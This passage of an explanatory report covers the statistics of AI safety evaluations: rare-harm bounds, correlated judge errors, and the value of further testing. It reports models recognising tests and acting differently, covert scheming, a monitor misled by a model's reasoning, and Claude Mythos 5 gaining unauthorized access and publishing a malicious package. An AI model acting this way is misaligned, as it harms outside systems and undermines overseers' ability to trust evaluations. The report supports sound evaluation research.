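Testers may also run each prompt too few times. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time will produce none in five attempts 77% of the time, but will almost certainly produce at least one in 60. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) address this by estimating how success rates are distributed across all tasks, instead of treating each task's observed rate as exact. They used five trials per task to predict results over 60. The average error fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one set of 30 competition problems, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions. With 30 tasks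 and five trials per task, their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend using the direct estimate once testers have run as many trials as they want to predict.

### Clean results and rare harms

For the most serious harms, a developer may see no harmful answers in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If all 520 answers on a widely used benchmark are clean, the limit is 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. That may be low enough for rude language, but it is far too high for instructions that could lead to mass casualties.

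A limit doesn't show whether a mitigation worked, because the rate may have been below it already. Kaur instead compares two possibilities, that the harmful rate is still p and that the mitigation has halved it. A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For p = 1 percent and n = 138, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)¹³⁸ = 0.50, so 138 clean answers double the odds that the rate has been halved. For p = 0.1 percent and n = 520, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.3. Someone who thought a halved rate and an unchanged rate equally likely would now give the halved rate a 56 percent chance. Doubling the odds when p = 0.1 percent takes 1,386 clean answers.

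Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, but its arithmetic is simple and correct. Its assumptions deserve more caution, because the calculation treats prompts as independent and considers only two possible rates. Nobody has good estimates of the real rates for the rarest harms.

A single harmful answer can be stronger evidence than a clean result. If an unimproved model gives harmful answers 0.1 percent of the time, one harmful answer among 520 makes the odds that the model has not improved 1.5 times as high. If the rate is 1 percent, one harmful answer is evidence of improvement, because an unimproved model should have produced about five.

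Comparing a model before and after a mitigation is even harder. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

A developer can also use a more informative test instead of adding prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1 percent rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt builds on the last. To know that the team would succeed 90 percent of the time, the developer has to test the team on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers almost never report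 this success rate.

### A trial that left the hazard open

A developer may also know too little about the hazard a mitigation is meant to reduce. The value of a filter against dangerous biology questions depends on how much the model's answers would help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of this question so far. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

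Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded, four in one group and five in the other. The variance of the logarithm of such a ratio is approximately 1/4 + 1/5, minus small terms for the sizes of the groups, so 70 more participants who all failed would have left the interval almost as wide. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 percent. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the rates that occurred, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

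Less demanding measures showed more signs that AI helped. Of the participants with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and participants with AI tended to get further in every task. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had left the planned one with little power, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a planned analysis.

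A regulator could wrongly conclude from the lack of a significant difference that AI gives no help, or from the pooled estimate that it does. The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to the models, users and tasks tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models and more practiced users may do better. One trial can't show how much the result would vary between laboratories or generations of models, just as one evaluation gives no estimate of the spread.

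### When another evaluation is worth its cost

A developer who is unsure how well a mitigation works can act now or gather more evidence first. More evidence is valuable only if it might change her decision. Its value is at most the expected value of perfect information, which is how much she could expect to gain by learning the mitigation's true effect before choosing.

Let δ be the mitigation's net benefit. After four evaluations, her belief about δ has a mean μ of 1.1 points and a standard deviation v of 3.3. If she adopts now, she expects to gain E[δ]. If she knew δ, she would adopt only when it was positive and expect to gain E[max(δ, 0)]. The difference is the average loss she would avoid by rejecting the mitigation when it isn't worth having:

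E[max(−δ, 0)] = vφ(μ/v) − μΦ(−μ/v),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the share of it below a given point. This comes to 3.33 × 0.379 − 1.08 × 0.373 = 0.86 points.

Before the four evaluations, the same calculation gave 0.79 points. The evaluations reduced her uncertainty, but they also moved her best guess closer to the point where her decision would change, so perfect information is now worth more.

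Real evidence is worth less than perfect information. To value it, she replaces v in the formula with the standard deviation of the change it could make to her best guess, which is the square root of the fall in her variance. The table assumes that the errors in new evaluations are independent of the errors in old ones. Its fourth row is a trial in real use, with 1,000 risky requests answered with the mitigation and 1,000 without it.

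| Further evidence | Remaining standard deviation | Chance that it reverses her decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 3.2 points | 11% | 0.05 points |
| Four evaluations | 2.9 points | 25% | 0.24 points |
| Twelve evaluations | 2.4 points | 32% | 0.48 points |
| Trial in real use | 1.7 points | 35% | 0.68 points |
| Perfect information | 0 | 37% | 0.86 points |

A fifth evaluation is worth little because it would change her mind only if it showed harm rising by more than 10 points. Four more evaluations are worth about five times as much as one more. A developer who considers evaluations one at a time could therefore reject each as not worth its cost, even though a batch would be.

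Whether more evaluations are worthwhile depends on how many people the decision affects. Over 100,000 risky requests, 0.05 percentage points is about 50 harmful answers, and 0.24 points is about 240. A small company might reasonably stop at four evaluations, while a large one should continue.

The value of perfect information also depends on the prior. It is only 0.15 points for the optimist, who is already confident that the mitigation is worth having, and 0.46 for the skeptic. A developer who believes in her product will therefore see little reason to test it further, so a regulator deciding whether to require more tests should calculate their value using his own prior.

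### Staged rollout and irreversible choices

Waiting for evidence can delay the mitigation's benefits. Suppose the decision will stand for a year and new evaluations take a month. If the developer holds the mitigation back during that month, she gives up a twelfth of the expected gain of 1.1 points, or 0.09 points averaged over the year. One evaluation, useful for the remaining eleven months, would be worth only 0.04 points, but four run at the same time would be worth 0.22, enough to justify the delay.

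But if she can withdraw the mitigation later, she can adopt it now and run the four evaluations while it is in use, which avoids the harm from delay. If adoption is permanent, she should wait for the four evaluations even though she already expects the mitigation to do more good than harm, because she couldn't withdraw it if the results were bad.

A staged rollout keeps the choice reversible and produces better evidence. The trial in real use has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 6 for the four evaluations, because it uses actual requests rather than someone's guess at them. It is more informative than twelve further evaluations. Leaving 1,000 requests without the mitigation causes expected harm equivalent to about 11 harmful answers. These figures assume that the requests come from many different people and that the developer grades the answers correctly.

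She can expand use in the same way, perhaps starting with the 3 percent growth that her cautious credit of 0.8 points allows and permitting more as live results come in. The plan should state in advance which results would stop the expansion, since taking a product away from people is harder than delaying their access to it.

Stages protect much less against rare and severe harms. Suppose a system has been used n times without a disaster, and the developer started from a uniform prior for the rate of disasters. The probability that the next m uses are also free of disasters is

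(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If she doubles total use after each clean stage, m equals n and the probability is only about one half. If each stage adds a tenth to total use, the probability is about 91 percent. A developer with good reasons beyond the clean record to think disasters are very rare would get higher figures.

Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), can't be taken in stages. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Releasing the model to trusted customers first would reveal problems in ordinary use, but few of those customers would try to misuse it. Evidence about determined misuse has to come from skilled attackers working for the developer before the weights are published.

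## When evaluations share their errors

Errors in different evaluations are often not independent, though the developer has so far treated them that way in her four. If the same judge model graded all four and misses a certain style of harmful answer, all four results may be too high. Their average is then less informative than the average of four independent results would be.

### The effective number of evaluations

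Suppose each of k results has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. (This ρ concerns mistakes in testing, not the correlation between the true effects of two mitigations.) The variance of the sum of the results is the sum of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For independent results it would be σ²/k, so the k correlated results are worth only

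effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. The statistician Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for decision-makers in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

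If ρ is 0.5 in the running example, the four evaluations are equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. The standard error of their average rises from 6 to 9.5 points, and the credit falls from 5.1 to 3.5 points. The developer should then reject the mitigation, because it needs a credit of at least 4 points to be justified. The last column of the table assumes that she keeps adding evaluations of the same kind and that their average stays at 12 points.

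| Correlation ρ | Effective number | Standard error | Credit from four evaluations | Credit from unlimited evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 points | 5.1 points | 12.0 points |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.8 points | 4.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 7.9 points | 4.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 9.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.1 points | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
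| 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

Her decision changes at a correlation of about 0.26. At 0.5, even unlimited evaluations of this kind wouldn't justify adoption. The cautious credit for exposure, the 10th percentile of her beliefs, falls from 0.8 to −1.2 points, so she would have to cut use by about 4 percent instead of letting it grow by 3 percent.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula around to find how many correlated results would match n₀ independent ones:

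k = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ).

At a correlation of 0.2, it takes sixteen evaluations to match four independent ones. At 0.25, no finite number is enough.

### Negative weights

When correlated results differ in precision, a plain average can be worse than the better result alone. For two estimates with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on the second that minimizes the variance of the combination is

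weight on the second = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and the first gets the rest. If the second estimate is the less precise one, its weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formula for any number of judges.

Suppose a careful evaluation with a standard error of 6 shows a reduction of 10 points, and a rough one with a standard error of 12 shows 16. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and the combined estimate is 8 points, lower than either result. An error that moves the careful result by 1 point moves the rough one by 1.6 on average, so a rough result 6 points above the careful one is a sign that a shared error has pushed both up.

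The combined estimate has a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 6 for the careful evaluation alone and 8.6 for the plain average. But this gain depends on estimating the correlation accurately. If the correlation were 0.5, the rough evaluation should get no weight, and using the negative weight would raise the standard error from 6 to 6.9. A developer who is unsure of the correlation loses little by ignoring the rough result.

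### Errors that cancel in a ranking

Rival mitigations tested with the same prompts and judge also share errors, which makes them easier to compare. Suppose filter A shows a reduction of 12 points and filter B shows 6, each with a standard error of 6. If the errors are independent, the difference between the reductions has a standard error of 8.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is only 3.8 points. For a developer who initially had no view about which filter was better, the chance that A is better rises from 76 to 94 percent.

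She learns nothing more from this about how much harm A removes, because an error that raises both results cancels in their difference but remains in each. The estimates for the eight filters used earlier to illustrate the James-Stein estimator have the same weakness. The average measured reduction was 2 points, and the estimate for the best filter was 4.5. If the judge overstated every reduction by 5 points, the average should have been −3 and the estimate for the best filter −0.5. The filters would stay in the same order, but none would be worth adopting. A prior learned from the same tests contains the same bias.

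Errors don't cancel if they depend on what each mitigation does to the answers. Afrin and Shihab studied panels of judges choosing among candidate answers. They separated a constant offset, which can't change the winner, from errors that vary with the answer. A search can exploit the varying errors that the judges share, such as when they all miss the same style of harmful answer.

Shared errors make the winner's curse worse. Suppose a developer tests ten worthless mitigations with four evaluations each. If all the errors are independent, the best-looking mitigation will appear to remove about 9 points on average. If the errors in each mitigation's four evaluations have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it will appear to remove about 15.

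### How often judges make the same mistakes

Developers often use a panel of judge models, hoping their mistakes will differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared its verdict with the majority of 100 human answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval: 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

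The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

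People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose. Kohli allowed for differences in difficulty and found they explained little of the gap. The effective number was also about 2 on a task where judges picked the better of two answers. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations among 13 judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which imply that the effective number can't exceed about 2.0 and 1.4, respectively. GPT-4 produced the reference labels for the third dataset, so they could reflect the same tendencies as the judges' ratings.

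A developer who picks the most accurate judge from each company may get a panel whose errors overlap more than she expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

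Kim and colleagues also graded models by whether their answers matched a judge model's. This method overrated models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had made the same mistake. Scores were often inflated more for models from the judge's own company.

These studies mostly concern language, knowledge and general answer quality. The results on favoritism were more reassuring in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a safety study in which judges from three companies graded the actions of AI agents. Replacing each judge that shared a company with the model under test changed the share of actions judged safe by at most 2.0 points. This is good evidence that the judges didn't favor their own company's models, but it couldn't reveal mistakes that all the judges shared. In a separate check, the majority verdict of a five-judge panel matched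 the human verdict on safety in only 66 of 84 cases.

The developer can't simply put Kohli's 0.39 into the formula for her four evaluations, because that figure describes verdicts on single items. Over hundreds of prompts, many one-off mistakes average out, but each judge's general tendency to be strict or lenient remains. Two judges could make different mistakes on individual prompts and still both be too lenient overall.

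### Families of prompts and repeated answers

The same formula applies within a single evaluation when prompts come in families, such as rewordings of one request. If n prompts are divided into families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. In an example from Kaur, families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective number to 29 percent of the actual number. An evaluation with 400 such prompts gives about as much information as one with 118 independent prompts.

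Shang and colleagues built 1,249 test items from 157 original scenarios, about eight from each. To calculate the uncertainty in their main comparison, they resampled whole scenarios instead of single items, which keeps related items together. A developer can do the same without estimating ρ if she has recorded which prompts are related.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a family. Kaur examines a result from the model card (a published summary of a model's properties and tests) for Anthropic's Claude 2. For 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of these were harmful.

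Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, that rate was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. The 1,640 responses also weren't independent, since according to the model card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information as 550 independent responses. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found that none reported how its results depended on one another.

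### Bias with a known direction

A shared error affects the credit in the same way whether the developer calls it correlation or bias, provided she doesn't know its direction. If the correlation is 0.5, half of each evaluation's error variance of 144 is shared, so the shared error has a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5 points.

If she has reason to think the tests are too favorable, she should also subtract the expected bias before shrinking the estimate. Suppose she thinks they overstate the effect by 3 points on average, with the same uncertainty of 8.5 points around that figure. She then starts from 9 points instead of 12, and her credit falls from 3.5 to 3.1 points.

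Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, may create such a bias. Let g be the share of test cases that the model recognizes, and suppose its harmful rate is h₁ in those cases and h₀ in the others. The measured rate is

g h₁ + (1 − g) h₀.

If awareness stays the same, part of the bias cancels in a comparison before and after a mitigation. But if the mitigation changes only how often the model recognizes a test, then

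measured reduction = (increase in g) × (h₀ − h₁),

even though nothing has changed in deployment.

Available measurements suggest this effect could be large enough to matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AISI that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark on controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. Multiplying the 33-point increase in recognition by the 15-point difference in unsafe actions gives an apparent 5-point reduction in unsafe actions. In the running example, a developer who accepted that estimate without adjustment would adopt a mitigation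 that did nothing, because 5 points exceeds the 4 points needed to justify adopting it. If she first shrank the estimate with the original weight of 0.31, she would credit the mitigation with 2.9 points and reject it.

This is only an illustration, because it combines different models and tasks. The *SayDo* result also may not be causal, since episodes that make a model suspicious may be easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behavior, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

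Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have given mixed results. According to a review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one group found that statements about being tested had little causal effect on the answers of open-weight models (models anyone can download). Another group found that such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Some experiments raise or lower this awareness by altering a model's internal activity, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that this may also directly change how often the model refuses.

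The same review describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims. The researchers measured covert actions, which a model conceals from the people it works for, and found that reasoning about being evaluated made these actions less frequent. Part of the measured improvement after training may therefore have come from models recognizing the tests. This is the bias in the formula above, and running more tests that models can recognize wouldn't remove it.

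Counting how often models mention being tested is an unreliable way to correct for the bias. AISI found that such mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent between the two Claude models, while recognition of tests rose. An overall recognition rate is not enough either. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a safety test from recognizing a test of ability, and notes that the overall rate can change while recognition of safety tests changes differently or hardly at all. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on 37 open models.

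Donnelly and colleagues tested whether researchers could detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its internal activity. They trained a model to add a § sign to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably predict the sign. The model reacted mainly to exam-style questions. On one standard set of harmful requests, it added the sign only 5 percent of the time unless told that it was in a test, so the experiment shows less about awareness of safety tests. Developers can't yet measure this bias well enough to subtract it precisely.

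### What Anthropic's audits missed

Evaluations can also share a gap in what they cover. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, all built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

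Anthropic says its audits before release "did not warn us" that misalignment of this severity was present. It had already reported milder forms of the behavior, but had never tested the models in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Repeating the existing tests, however often, would not have shown how the models behaved in that situation.

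Anthropic then built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is fairly confident that the newer models are better, but warns against taking the rates literally, because the automated tester tried to provoke harmful actions and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in deployment.

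Evaluation awareness may have made the mitigation look less effective in these results than it is. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model appeared to believe that the situation was fake in some way. A model that thinks harm in a simulation is acceptable could look worse in tests than in use. Developers therefore should not assume that awareness always makes a mitigation look too good, which is the bias they usually fear.

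The assessment also describes a decision about a mitigation, a set of early training exercises that taught Mythos 5 to respect limits. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with the exercises and another without them. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

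In a later comparison, Anthropic graded model versions from 1 (best) to 10 on their tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. A version trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released version averaged about 4.1. The original tests hadn't measured this tendency closely. A small difference on those tests was therefore weak evidence that the exercises had little effect, and adding more tests that missed the same behavior wouldn't have strengthened that evidence.

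### People who count the same evidence twice

Even a developer who knows that her evaluations overlap may fail to account for the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied this error experimentally in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants estimated an unknown number from several reports and earned more for accurate answers. In some versions, the reports partly repeated the same information.

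Enke and Zimmermann measured how much people neglected the overlap between reports, on a scale from 0 (allowing for it fully) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was 0.68 among the 47 participants who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent ones. When the stakes were raised so that average earnings almost doubled, the median was still 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0, although individuals still varied widely.

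If the developer in the running example neglected the correlation to the same degree, she would credit the mitigation with 4.6 points, which is 68 percent of the way from the correct 3.5 to the naive 5.1, and wrongly adopt it. Most participants in the experiments had the mathematical skill to answer correctly, and drawing their attention to the overlap and the underlying independent information had large effects. This suggests that someone who reports four evaluations should state which of them used the same judge, prompts or software.

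### Estimating the correlation

The developer can't learn the shared error from how well her evaluations agree. Write each result as

xᵢ = θ + c + uᵢ,

where c is the shared error and uᵢ is the evaluation's own. If the true effect were 5 points lower and the shared error 5 points higher, every result would be exactly the same. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version of this, and conclude that researchers need either an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

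The spread between results also understates the total error, because it reflects only the part of the error that differs between evaluations. If the developer had estimated the error of 12 points from that spread, and the errors had a correlation of 0.5, each evaluation's total error would be 17 points. Her credit would be 2.8 points instead of 3.5.

She can estimate the correlation between the evaluations' errors from past mitigations whose effects she later measured in real use. She subtracts each mitigation's later measurement from all of its evaluation results, then checks whether the differences rise and fall together across mitigations. Noise in the later measurements will make the errors look more correlated than they are, because she subtracts the same noise from every evaluation of a mitigation. If the evaluations had independent errors with a standard error of 12 points, and the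 later measurement had a standard error of 6 points, the apparent correlation would be 36/(144 + 36) = 0.2.

Afrin and Shihab's solution uses two outside measurements with independent errors. The developer subtracts one measurement from the first evaluation and the other from the second, then calculates the covariance of the two differences. The measurements' errors average out, leaving the covariance of the evaluations' errors. This works best when the measurements come from different methods, such as a trial in real use and a panel of human graders. But with only a dozen past mitigations, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between two evaluations would have a standard error of about 0.2.

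Without such records, she has to judge the correlation herself. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that people judged correlations somewhat better when they had experience with the quantities or training in a method, and that averaging the answers from several methods could also help. She can also compare her range of plausible values with 0.26, the correlation at which her decision changes. If she thinks the correlation is between 0.3 and 0.6, she should reject the mitigation without estimating the correlation more precisely. Kaur recommends publishing the estimated correlation, or at least an upper bound, so that others can make the same comparison.

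### Making evaluations less alike

Changing how the evaluations work can help more than adding more of them. Suppose the error variance of 144 consists of 48 from the judge, 24 from the source of the prompts and 72 from causes specific to each evaluation. If four evaluations share the judge and the source, their errors have a pairwise correlation of 72/144 = 0.5. The table assumes that the average stays at 12 points under each change.

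| Design | Credit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four evaluations, same judge and prompt source | 3.5 points | Reject |
| Eight evaluations, same judge and prompt source | 3.6 points | Reject |
| Four evaluations, different judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 | 3.9 points | Reject |
| Four evaluations, different judges with independent errors | 4.3 points | Adopt |
| Four evaluations, same judge, with its errors fully corrected | 4.8 points | Adopt |

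In the last design, people grade a random sample of the answers. If the judge finds a reduction of 12 points over all the answers, but overstates it by 4 points on the sample, the corrected estimate is 8 points. Arawjo recommends sampling separately from the groups with and without the mitigation, and never using the sample to tune the judge.

When the judge has graded very many answers, adding its grades to n human grades gives about as much information as n/(1 − r²) human grades alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. If r² is 0.5, the judge doubles the effective number of human grades. If r² is below 0.2, the gain is less than a quarter, and Arawjo considers such a judge not worth using. The sampling error of the human grades remains, so the fully corrected judge in the table is the best case.

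Giving graders different information can also reduce the overlap in their errors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor needed the reasoning because it found nothing suspicious in the actions alone. It therefore makes sense to show one grader the reasoning and another only the actions.

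Prompts from different authors, or from real users, reduce the part of the error that comes from the prompt source. A trial in real use also avoids most of the cues that reveal a test. The trial of 2,000 requests considered earlier has a standard error of about 2 points, which makes it as informative as 36 independent evaluations. Evaluations with a correlation of 0.5 can never be more informative than two independent ones, however many are run. The trial can replace them only for harms common enough to appear among 2,000 requests. People should grade at least a sample of the answers, because a faulty judge would be just as faulty in real use.
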